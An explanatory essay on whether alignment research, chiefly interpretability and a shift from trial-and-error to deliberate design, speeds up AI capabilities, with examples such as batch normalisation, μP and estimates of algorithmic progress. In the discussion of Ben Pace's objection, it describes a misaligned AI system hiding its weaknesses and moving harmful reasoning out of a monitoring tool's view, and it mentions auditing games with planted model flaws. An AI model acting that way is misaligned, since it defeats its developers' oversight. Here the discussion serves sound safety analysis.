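# Alignment research and the move from trial and error to deliberate design in deep learning

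## Alignment, capabilities and the concern about speeding up AI

Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid catastrophic behaviour. A researcher might study how a language model picks up patterns from earlier in a text, hoping the same methods will one day expose a model that deceives its users. An engineer at another company could then use her published finding to build a stronger model. People who work on AI safety disagree about how often this happens and whether the gain in safety makes up for it.

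People often describe deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, as a process of trial and error in which engineers try many changes and keep the ones that raise a score, often without knowing why they work. The alternative, deliberate design, means choosing changes because one understands why a model works. If few people do this, alignment researchers who seek that understanding for safety's sake could advance capabilities out of proportion to their numbers.

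### How engineers train and improve a network

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, or neurons. Each connection between two neurons has a strength, called its weight, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. An input passes through the layers as lists of numbers, which each layer transforms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first layers of an image model may detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces. These features emerge in training without anyone writing them by hand.

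For a language model, training begins with predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how badly it did:

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. An algorithm then works out, for each weight w, how a small change in it would alter the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that brings the loss down:

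w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step many times. SmolLM3, a fairly small language model from the AI company Hugging Face, trained on 11 trillion tokens in batches of 2.3 million, or nearly five million steps.

Almost every part of the procedure involves a choice. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a long account of how the company's team built SmolLM3, includes the settings of a test model with about one billion weights:

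| Part | What it is | Setting in the test model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The kinds of layers, their number and how they connect | A transformer with 16 layers and 32 attention heads in each |
| Data | The text used for training, and its proportions | 70% educational web pages, 20% Python code, 10% mathematics |
| Optimiser | The rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change of weights | AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight to its recent slopes |
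| Hyperparameters | Settings that engineers fix in advance | A learning rate that climbs to 0.0005 over 2,000 steps and then falls to a tenth of that; about 1.5 million tokens per step |

Most leading models are transformers. Their attention heads let them draw on the earlier tokens that matter most for the current one.

Intuition is unreliable for choosing these settings. Hugging Face reports that adding scientific papers to the training data often fails to help and can even hurt small models, probably because their style is so narrow, even though they seem like excellent training material. The team therefore relied on ablations, which are shorter or smaller training runs in which they changed one thing and compared the result with a baseline. When a change helped, it became part of the next baseline. The team ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3. The ablations and debugging took 161,280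 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one specialised chip), compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

A model can have a lower loss without being more capable. For example, training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on ordinary web pages because the next token is easier to predict. Engineers therefore also compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of questions in areas such as school mathematics or programming.

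This first stage, pre-training, produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, engineers may train the model further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier capability gains came mostly from larger models and more data, but during 2025 they came increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Much alignment research also takes place at the post-training stage.

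### Interpretability and RLHF

Because training sets the weights, engineers can know every weight in a model and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally. Its mechanistic branch tries to reconstruct the network's algorithms from the weights, much as a programmer might work out what a piece of software does without its source code. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that such work could help reveal whether an AI system is deceiving people, but could also suggest more capable architectures.

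Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is used to train models toward goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. People judge a model's outputs, typically by choosing the better of two answers. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward for training the first. Developers have used RLHF to train models to write better summaries and to decline harmful requests.

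### When safety work raises capabilities

General capabilities are a model's ability across many tasks, as distinct from how it uses that ability. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give as examples accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and sequential decision-making. They compare this to the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. A person can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind, and Hendrycks and Mazeika see no reason to expect that raw intelligence will make an AI system honest or kind.

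A capability externality is an unintended gain in general capabilities caused by safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika note that a new version of a model may score better on a measure of safety without being more capable in general, or because it has become more capable overall. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from the safety score alone, so Hendrycks and Mazeika want them to measure general capabilities as well.

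Work on truthfulness can easily mix alignment with capabilities. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by matching its confidence to how often it is right (calibration), or by reporting what it holds to be true (honesty). Greater accuracy is a gain in general capabilities, so Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers concentrate on calibration and honesty. They also show that the overlap between safety and capabilities varies by problem. Image models with higher accuracy tend to be better at anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike their training data, but some methods improve anomaly detection without making the model more accurate.

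*Safetywashing* (2024) applies the same idea to benchmarks. It recommends that developers of safety benchmarks report how strongly scores correlate with general capabilities, and that companies claim safety progress only for gains that greater capability does not explain.

Alignment research is still hard to separate from capabilities research. Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, argues that alignment is a type of capability, since a brilliant system that does not do what its owner wants is of little use. If that is right, commercial developers will want the results of almost any alignment research with direct applications. Steiner finds this partly reassuring, because people mostly want RLHF for its intended purpose of getting complicated human preferences into an AI system. The remaining danger, in Steiner's view, is that alignment work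 makes large models more profitable before anyone knows how to make much more powerful ones safe.

Guest and colleagues describe several ways alignment work can speed up capabilities besides engineers borrowing its findings. A better-behaved model earns its developer more money, which can fund the next model, and a more useful model can help with AI research. Researchers who mainly want to advance capabilities may win grants meant for alignment. Warnings about how powerful AI could become may also attract people to build it. Concern about large-scale risks played some part in the founding of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, three of the leading developers.

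### Differential progress

The usual standard for judging such side effects comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people could influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

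*Differential progress*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, later extended the idea from technology to any kind of progress that reduces risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the original concept in an academic paper, with advanced AI and biotechnology in mind. In debates about alignment, differential progress usually means progress on alignment relative to general capabilities, and Hendrycks and Mazeika accordingly write about improving the ratio of safety to capabilities.

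However, the ratio of alignment progress to capabilities progress doesn't account for lost time. A finding that helps alignment a great deal and capabilities a little improves the ratio, but it still makes powerful systems arrive sooner. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how useful the lost time would have been.

### Why faster progress might be a cost

In this debate, a timeline is the time remaining until AI systems reach some specified high level of ability. If that level is five years away and a finding brings it forward by a month, alignment researchers have 59 months left instead of 60. Even a loss this small matters because it affects everyone in the field, including people whose work had nothing to do with the finding.

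At the end of 2026, many people think timelines are short. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the independent evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was progressing about twice as fast as a year earlier, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

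People who worry about speeding up AI argue that nobody yet knows how to align much more powerful systems, so safeguards need to stay ahead of dangerous capabilities. Some add that parts of alignment research need years of unhurried thought, which extra staff cannot replace. AI's growing role in its own development makes the concern more pressing. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors), Luisa Rodriguez cites METR's estimate that about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up comes from using its own AI in research, and warns that each generation leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI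 backed the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed.

On the other side, delay has victims too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that AI far beyond human ability might cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model people alive today have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if such a system arrives and goes well. With a probability x that it kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy as long as

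(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. That figure compares launching now with never launching. Once Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety research proceeds, waiting can pay, and for many settings of the model the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. On that plan a faster approach is welcome so long as the pause really happens.

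The calculation covers only people now alive and leaves future generations for separate treatment. This limit matters a great deal, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom has long had some sympathy for speed. The section of *Existential Risks* that proposed differential technological development also argued for getting superintelligence early to help reduce other dangers.

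Another reason to worry less about speeding up AI is that alignment research may become easier once more capable systems exist, both to study and to help with the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika are not persuaded that safety researchers should therefore advance capabilities themselves. They do not consider capabilities inherently bad, and they expect humanity to need them eventually. But many other people are already advancing them, and safety researchers can wait for the results while working on problems that fewer people have taken up.

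## The argument, premise by premise

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, 2019) describes how interpretability might move deep learning from trial and error to deliberate design. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time. Hubinger wrote the post after long discussions with him, but warned that it was an interpretation of Olah's beliefs and might not match them exactly. In a comment, Olah called the account pretty accurate. He gave much of the credit for the ideas to a group of researchers around *Distill*, a journal he had founded, and added that some of them would disagree with him about safety.

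### What the 2019 post proposed

Olah hoped interpretability would make AI safer in four ways. First and most important, developers could inspect a model before releasing it and start again if it had learned something dangerous. Second, they could design models deliberately instead of by trial and error. Third, they could train a model on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer itself. Fourth, they could use a trained network as a "microscope", studying what it had learned about the world without letting it act.

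In Hubinger's account, machine learning researchers try many techniques on a benchmark and see which ones work. With much better tools, they could work out why a model succeeds, use that knowledge to improve it, and learn how it is likely to fail. Olah also expected attitudes to change. Someone who has only seen people build bridges by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger pile, but after watching an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would find a bridge built without analysis alarming. Similarly, if researchers normally understood part of a model, they would notice how much they still didn't know.

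Hubinger also thought all this would probably speed up capabilities. The post reports that Olah saw this as a real drawback but was willing to bet that the benefits were larger. He compared design by people who understand their models with neural architecture search, in which a program automatically tries many network designs. If those people can beat the programs, capabilities advance faster, but the field also moves to a way of working that Olah expected to help alignment significantly. If they can't, capabilities don't speed up, and interpretability is still useful for inspecting models.

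This leaves out a middle case. Engineers could use a few findings to narrow the range of designs they try, but still choose among them by score. They would get better models sooner without understanding them much better, and the change in working habits that Olah hoped for might never come.

In the comments, Olah described the existing methods as "formidable competitors" to deliberate design. He therefore expected interpretability to be useful well before it sped up capabilities, and wrote that he would be more cautious if it seemed to be doing so already. Those methods have since become much stronger competitors, because companies such as Anthropic use their own AI to speed up research. Human insight now has to outperform far more than an automated search over network designs, although AI systems could also do some of the reasoning.

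### The five premises

Nobody in the discussion under the post set out the case against this research in full. It needs five premises:

1. Deep learning improves mainly by trial and error.
2. The field under-invests in reasoning about how to improve models, so an extra hour of reasoning would achieve more than an extra hour of trying things.
3. More such reasoning would raise general capabilities noticeably.
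4. Researchers who care about safety would supply the reasoning, or make it standard practice.
5. The gain to capabilities would be large relative to the gain to alignment.

People can accept the first few and stop there, and what follows depends on where they stop:

| Premises accepted | What follows |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about what should change, since trial and error may be the best method available |
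| 1 and 2 | Researchers could spend some of their time better, though the loss might be small |
| 1 to 3 | Deliberate design would speed up AI, whoever took it up |
| 1 to 4 | Alignment research of this kind speeds up AI |
| 1 to 5 | It also does more harm than good, if faster progress is a cost |

Premises 3 and 4 alone are enough for a speed-up. The claims about under-investment and trial and error explain why a fairly small number of safety researchers might have a large effect. Without those claims, a safety researcher who improved models would add about as much as one more capabilities researcher.

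Olah accepted that the field works by trial and error and neglects understanding, and he wanted to change that. He was unsure whether deliberate design could compete, and he bet against premise 5. That bet depends on how much more productive alignment research becomes. Suppose AGI is 60 months away, and a new way of working brings it forward by six months but makes alignment research more productive by a fraction a. If every month is worth the same, alignment comes out ahead when

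54 × (1 + a) > 60

or when a is more than about 11%.

Many people on both sides of the debate accept the premise that deep learning has progressed by trial and error. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the EA Forum, attributes basically all progress in the field to experiment, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions".

**Under-investment.** Hubinger's post suggests that academics in machine learning may neglect explaining how existing models work, because they build careers mostly on papers that set benchmark records. This matters less in companies, which would profit from any cheaper way to improve their models. Steven Byrnes commented on the post that he expected the field to learn by default why particular architectures and settings work, because researchers who understood this would outcompete those who relied on automated search. If he is right, safety researchers may bring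 such advances forward, but many would have come anyway.

**A noticeable gain.** Olah explained in the comments why understanding might help engineers. Most machine learning experiments give a researcher only one or two bits of information (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question), because they show only whether the loss went up or down from a baseline. A researcher who understood the resulting model could learn far more from each experiment. For example, Olah's team had found a cluster of neurons that detected three-dimensional curvature and geometry, all formed in one place in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. Anyone who wanted the network to be better at this could try adding neurons there.

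But Olah admitted that this had achieved little. While his team spent a long time arriving at that suggestion, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results. The example shows how understanding could guide design and why it was hard to compete with trial and error in 2019.

Byrnes distinguished two kinds of understanding. Researchers can understand the weights and activity of a particular trained model, which he thought was great for safety. Or they can understand why a certain architecture, learning algorithm or setting works well, which he thought helped capabilities a lot and safety little. If the two are separate, interpretability researchers could study trained models indefinitely without helping anyone design a better one. Olah replied that many people expect the first kind of understanding to lead to the second, and gave the curvature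 neurons as an example.

To supply this understanding, safety researchers must be able to get it. In Hubinger's post, Olah imagines turning a network into code that people can read, even if the code is as long as the Linux kernel. The commenter Wei Dai asked what it would mean for such code to be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, suggested that an interpretable version should be able to replace the original without losing final accuracy. Another commenter, Ofer, asked about AlphaGo Zero and whether some kinds of training are more dangerous than others, but neither commenter raised faster progress. About a year later, Daniel Filan wrote in a review of the post that Olah's team had made some headway by inspecting neurons and weights by hand, but he didn't expect this to scale.

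Researchers have since become more doubtful. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, look back on their own past interpretability research. Greenblatt asks whether people have given up on decoding whole models into readable code. He points to auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to find it. In the games he knew of, investigators succeeded by noticing which individual features were active, without a detailed explanation of the model. This slightly eases the worry about a speed-up, since shallow tools may be enough to find a flaw but less useful for designing a better model. But it also makes the benefits Olah expected from deliberate design less likely.

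**Whether capabilities gain more.** Raemon, a commenter, worried that the bet could go wrong because AI that nobody understands might never become generally intelligent, while moderately well-understood designs could, without being reliable enough to align. Hubinger thought this unlikely, because evolution produced general intelligence by blind search and black-box methods were already powerful. Progress since 2019 supports him. *What just happened?*, a post by a former OpenAI researcher, notes that AI has come much closer to general intelligence without anyone learning anything fundamentally new about what intelligence is.

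Hubinger's own argument starts from the premise that there are many ways to build AGI, some faster than others and some easier to make safe. If interpretability opens up an approach that is both fast and relatively safe, then even developers who ignore safety and choose the fastest approach will end up with a better one. This argument is strong when the new approach replaces a more dangerous one, but weaker when developers use the same findings to speed up the approach they were already taking.

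### Three routes to faster progress

A safety researcher might herself find a way to improve models. Olah's idea of adding neurons for three-dimensional geometry was a modest attempt at this. The speed-up from such discoveries depends on how many safety researchers there are and how often they look for improvements, which is not usually their aim.

Other people might also use work that an alignment researcher publishes for safety reasons to advance capabilities. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares supports interpretability research but urges researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance capabilities. He would like people at different organisations to form a network, promise not to use their understanding to advance capabilities, and share freely with one another. He accepts that sharing insights less widely would harm research.

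Olah's larger ambition was for the whole field to change how it works. In the change Hubinger's post describes, researchers would improve models mainly by using interpretability tools to find out what the models are doing, and a large part of the field would catalogue the circuits inside networks instead of building new networks. Olah thought this work would attract people who couldn't afford to train the largest models. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already know how to study complicated networks of connections. *Distill* gave such people a recognised journal where a good explanation could count as a publication.

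Only the move to deliberate design depends on the claim that deep learning neglects careful thought. Any kind of safety research can produce improvements or findings that others use, even in a field that already reasons about its models as much as it should. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the past decade. Most of the work it describes involved training and scaling models, without a general move to deliberate design.

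A change of method could also have a far larger effect than you'd expect from the number of safety researchers. Suppose a dozen people persuaded 10,000 engineers to adopt a habit that made each 1% more productive. The gain would equal 100 extra engineers, even if the dozen never improved a model themselves. Soares's proposal would do little to prevent this, because a habit can't become normal across a field while its inventors keep it secret.

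Olah asked machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all of them wanted it to give them steps for improving their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow quickly once it could do this, but that it would then also help capabilities. So a safety researcher who wants the field to change can't easily wait for a version of interpretability that helps only with safety.

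By 2026, companies were pursuing deliberate design as a business. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, the interpretability company Goodfire calls current training an expensive process of "guess-and-check". Goodfire wants to use interpretability to steer what a model learns during training, and compares this change to the move from selective breeding to genetic engineering. Its website says its mission is to build "safe and powerful AI" and argues that every engineering discipline was held back until someone worked out the fundamental science it needed.

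According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the company announced this plan along with a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion. The funding weakens the idea that deliberate design depends on people who care mainly about safety, since investors will pay for it if they expect better models. It doesn't prove that the method works.

### The reply from ordinary engineering

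Raemon was somewhat suspicious of Olah's reasoning because it seemed a little too clever. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that it seemed that way only to people who divide research into capabilities and alignment. He suggested starting from ordinary engineering, where building something useful that does what you want requires learning how the parts work and combining them deliberately. Parts thrown together at random either fail or have unintended side effects. Shah thought AI looked like an exception only because people don't see all the random attempts that fail. On this view, it is good for people to understand AI better even if AGI arrives sooner.

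Others have made similar arguments. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* raises concerns about the dangers of such research, but also points out that models nobody understands are harder to use, harder to improve and riskier to rely on. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), like Steiner, counts safety and alignment as capabilities. The division still has some use. Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Hubinger's post, had read the post as mainly about changes that make AI more capable while adding essentially no understanding. His main example was more computing power, which Shah's argument does not defend.

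Bridge building supports Shah up to a point. An engineer who can calculate the stresses in a bridge knows which joints to strengthen and which beams she can leave out because they carry almost no load. The same calculation makes the bridge safer and cheaper, so it would be odd to call half of it safety research and the other half capabilities research.

Yet cheaper bridges can lead to more collapses. Suppose a region has 100 bridges built by guesswork, each with a 1% chance of collapsing. On average, one will collapse. Engineers then learn to calculate stresses, which halves the risk and makes bridges so cheap that the region replaces the old ones with 300 new ones. The expected number of collapses rises to 1.5, even though each bridge is safer.

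Better understanding of AI could have the same effect. It might make each system somewhat safer while letting many more developers afford powerful ones, including developers who spend the savings on capabilities and skip the safety work. Bridge builders can also learn from a collapse, but the builders of a very powerful AI system won't have that chance if its first serious failure is irreversible.

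Raemon made the related point, in reply to Shah, that some understanding could be more dangerous than none if it is enough to build a powerful system but not enough to control it. Shah was sceptical because this requires more assumptions about the world than the claim that understanding helps. The argument also seemed to him to prove too much. If researchers must pass through a stage where they can build capable but unsafe systems, and that stage is fatal, then alignment has no chance. The best plan would be to race ahead in the hope of skipping the stage, or to work in secret until someone knew how to build a system both capable and safe.

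Shah offered those plans as signs that the argument had gone wrong, but Soares went on to recommend something close to the second plan. Raemon's worry also matters even if the dangerous stage isn't necessarily fatal. The stage could be survivable if it is short or if developers are careful, and in that case it matters how soon they enter it and how much they know by then.

Ben Pace raised a different objection in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. Shah's rule works for most engineering because the product isn't trying to defeat its builder. Pace imagined a flawed bridge that looks for its own weaknesses, hides them from the engineers, and waits until it can bring itself down along with every other bridge. A powerful AI system with the wrong goals might behave similarly. Its developers would then need it to be secure against an intelligent opponent as well as useful.

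Partial understanding of a model may not be enough to prevent harmful reasoning. Pace compared the problem to prisoners who do maintenance work around a prison. If guards start watching one office block, they can reward good work there and punish any plotting. The prisoners will get more useful work done in that block, but anyone digging a tunnel can move to the next one. Similarly, a tool that reveals some of a model's reasoning could help developers make the model more useful while harmful reasoning continues in the parts the tool doesn't reveal.

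Shah's answer was that developers should avoid creating such an opponent. They could train AI systems to try to do what people want, limit how powerful the systems become, or not build them. Tools for detecting bad goals as they form would need a very low failure rate, but they wouldn't have to work against a hostile superintelligence. Shah also said he would be much less optimistic if he expected AI to become vastly more powerful in one sudden jump. If progress is gradual, developers have time to find and correct bad goals while systems are still weak, and partial understanding is more useful.

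One of Goodfire's demonstrations shows how closely the two uses of understanding can overlap. The company examined how a model changes when it trains on text that does basic mathematics in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training teaches the model both the mathematics and the pirate talk. Goodfire splits each update to the model into labeled parts, so that a developer could keep the mathematics and drop the pirate talk. Simply deleting the pirate part fails because the model learns the pirate talk another way, but Goodfire says that other algorithms can prevent this.

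Goodfire expects this approach to help models learn from fewer examples and to keep their values closer to what people intend. That fits Shah's view that one kind of understanding serves both purposes. But the developer decides what the model should learn, so a company could use the method to remove a tendency to deceive, or caution that its customers found annoying.

A simpler objection to Shah's reply is that alignment may not need much understanding. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* predicts that people will align deep learning systems much as they built them, by experiment and with little theory. If so, deliberate design has less to offer alignment than Olah hoped, and it is harder to justify even a small speed-up on the grounds that understanding makes AI safer.

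## Does deep learning advance by trial and error?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi told a leading machine learning conference that the field had become "alchemy". He and Ben Recht had just won a test-of-time award there for an earlier paper. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that Rahimi meant researchers relied on more and more tricks that worked well but that nobody understood. Alchemists made useful discoveries too. The post, written by a cryptography teacher, also compares early cryptography, before Claude Shannon and others gave it a mathematical basis, to alchemy.

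Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, found the charge insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he wrote that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them. People built steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics, because theorists rarely take up a complicated phenomenon until it matters in practice. He also thought the complaint was dangerous, because machine learning researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years in favour of methods they could prove things about, although neural networks often worked well. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

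Rahimi and Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, replied that they wanted better experiments more than theorems, and did not want to slow down invention. They thought experimental work had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until something worked. They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run to explain a puzzling system.

Both sides accepted that practice had run ahead of understanding, but they disagreed about whether this was a fault. LeCun's own example of the aeroplane fits both views. The Wright brothers flew without a full theory of flight, but only after they had found the published data on wings unreliable, built a wind tunnel and tested more than 200 wing shapes. They worked by trial and error, and measured accurately enough to find out what was wrong with their earlier gliders.

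Rahimi and Recht also described how trial and error can make deliberate improvements harder. Engineers adjust their models until the usual training algorithms work well on them. A new algorithm that reduces the training loss faster can then do worse on new data, because the models were selected to suit the old algorithm.

### Batch normalisation

One of the talk's examples was batch normalisation, which Rahimi and Recht admired but said nobody understood. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the method at Google. For each neuron, it takes the values the neuron produces across a small batch of training examples, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

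x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here σ² is the variance of the values in the batch, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network then computes

y = γx̂ + β

and learns γ and β during training, so it can restore the original values if that works best.

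Ioffe and Szegedy expected this to help because each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which change whenever those layers' weights change. The layer has to keep adjusting to new inputs. They called this change in inputs internal covariate shift and thought training would go faster if the inputs had a steady mean and variance. They also worked out that the training algorithm must take the normalisation into account. Otherwise it might keep increasing a constant that the normalisation immediately subtracts, so the constant would grow forever without reducing the loss.

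Batch normalisation let an image-recognition network reach its earlier accuracy with 14 times fewer training steps, and within three years most deep learning models used it by default.

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation works because it steadies the inputs to each layer. They compared an ordinary image network, one with batch normalisation, and one in which they added random noise after each normalisation. The mean and variance of the noise changed at every step, so layers in the noisy network received even less stable inputs than those in the ordinary one. If steady inputs explained the method's success, the noisy network should have trained poorly. It trained almost as well as the one with plain batch normalisation, and much better than the ordinary network. When they added the same amount of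 noise to the ordinary network, it couldn't train at all.

They also measured the shift by calculating, for each layer, the slope of the loss before and after updating all the earlier layers. A big difference would mean that the updates had changed the layer's optimisation problem. Batch normalisation often made the difference bigger. In a simplified 25-layer network, the two slopes were nearly identical without batch normalisation and almost unrelated with it.

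Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of the weights. In a rugged landscape, the slope at one point is a poor guide to the ground nearby, so the training algorithm has to take small steps. Early in training, batch normalisation reduced how much the slope changed along the direction of travel by a factor of nearly 100. This lets engineers use higher learning rates. Other ways of normalising also smoothed the landscape and worked about as well, even though they made each layer's inputs less stable.

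*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepted the evidence against the covariate shift explanation and suggested that batch normalization may work partly by letting training adjust the length and direction of a neuron's weights separately.

Researchers therefore arrived at batch normalisation by reasoning, but they were probably wrong about why it worked. Benchmark scores showed that the method was useful without revealing the mistake, which researchers found through controlled experiments of the kind Rahimi and Recht had asked for. The better explanation didn't immediately lead to a much better method. The alternatives that Santurkar and colleagues tried were mostly about as good as the original, so people who had used batch normalisation without understanding it had lost little.

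### Tuning a large model by tuning a small one

Theory was more useful in helping engineers choose settings for large models. The best learning rate depends on a network's width, which is the number of neurons in a layer. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that the best rate for one simple image network shifted about tenfold as the width increased from 256 to 8,192. Settings that suit a small model can therefore fail badly on a large one, but tuning the large model directly means paying for many large training runs.

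Their solution, maximal update parametrisation or μP, specifies how the starting weights and learning rates should change with width. The idea is similar to rescaling a sum of random numbers. A sum of n independent random numbers with an average of zero typically grows in proportion to √n. Suppose the best multiplier for a sum of 100 such numbers is 0.2. For 10,000 numbers the sum is typically ten times as large, so the best multiplier is 0.02. If you write the multiplier as α/√n, the best α is 2 in both cases, so you can find it on the small problem and reuse it on the large one.

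A very simple network shows why the learning rate needs similar treatment. The network multiplies an input x by n input weights u, multiplies each result by an output weight v, and adds everything up:

f(x) = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) × x

After one training step with a learning rate of 1, each output weight v becomes v + θu, where θ depends on the data. This adds a new term to the output:

θ × (u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) × x

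In the standard setup each u² averages about 1, so the sum in brackets is about n. The same training step therefore changes the output 32 times as much at a width of 8,192 as at a width of 256. μP divides the learning rate for the output weights by n, which makes the new term about θx at any width. It adjusts the other weights to match.

Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned the training settings of a model with 40 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then used the same settings to train a model with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much computation as training the larger model.

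The theory covers changes in width, but Yang, Hu and colleagues had only experimental evidence that settings carry over when a model gets deeper or trains for longer. Settings meant to stop a model from memorising its training data don't carry over. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count μP as a success but note that its mathematics describes networks of unlimited width and doesn't fully explain why it works so well at practical sizes.

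μP also depends on trial and error. Engineers still try many settings on the small model, and the theory tells them how to make the results hold for the large one. So a field can rely heavily on experiments and still gain a lot from someone who works out which experiments are informative.

### Where the gains came from

Researchers have tried to divide the field's overall progress by source. They usually measure an improvement by the computing power it saves, so a new method that matches an old one with a tenth of the computing power has a gain of 10×. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of language models that better algorithms had produced a total gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

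In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether that number reflects a steady stream of small discoveries. They took a small modern transformer and replaced its improvements one at a time, including its optimiser, its normalisation and the way it marks each token's position. Most of the improvements gave gains of less than 2×. Together, the tested improvements gave a gain of 7.9× over an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlapped.

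They then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach a modest loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023 gave the following breakdown:

| Source | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with early transformers | 352× | 72% |
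| Dividing computing power better between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. On these figures, two large changes account for 88% of the progress, and many small ones account for the rest. The transformer dates from 2017, but its advantage kept growing as companies bought more computing power, so some of the progress that seemed to come from a series of new ideas came from spending more on computing power for one idea.

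The table's second row is good evidence that the field had neglected careful study. Developers had chosen model sizes using a rule derived from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, data and computing power. The rule was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were small and left out some of the model's parameters. Correcting it helped more at 2023 budgets than all the small improvements combined.

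In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho questions the extrapolation because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, while the conclusions extend to amounts of computation around a million times larger. He also criticizes his own earlier work for assuming that all companies had equally good software at any given time, and he accepts a critic's point that the true rate of progress might be as much as nine times slower.

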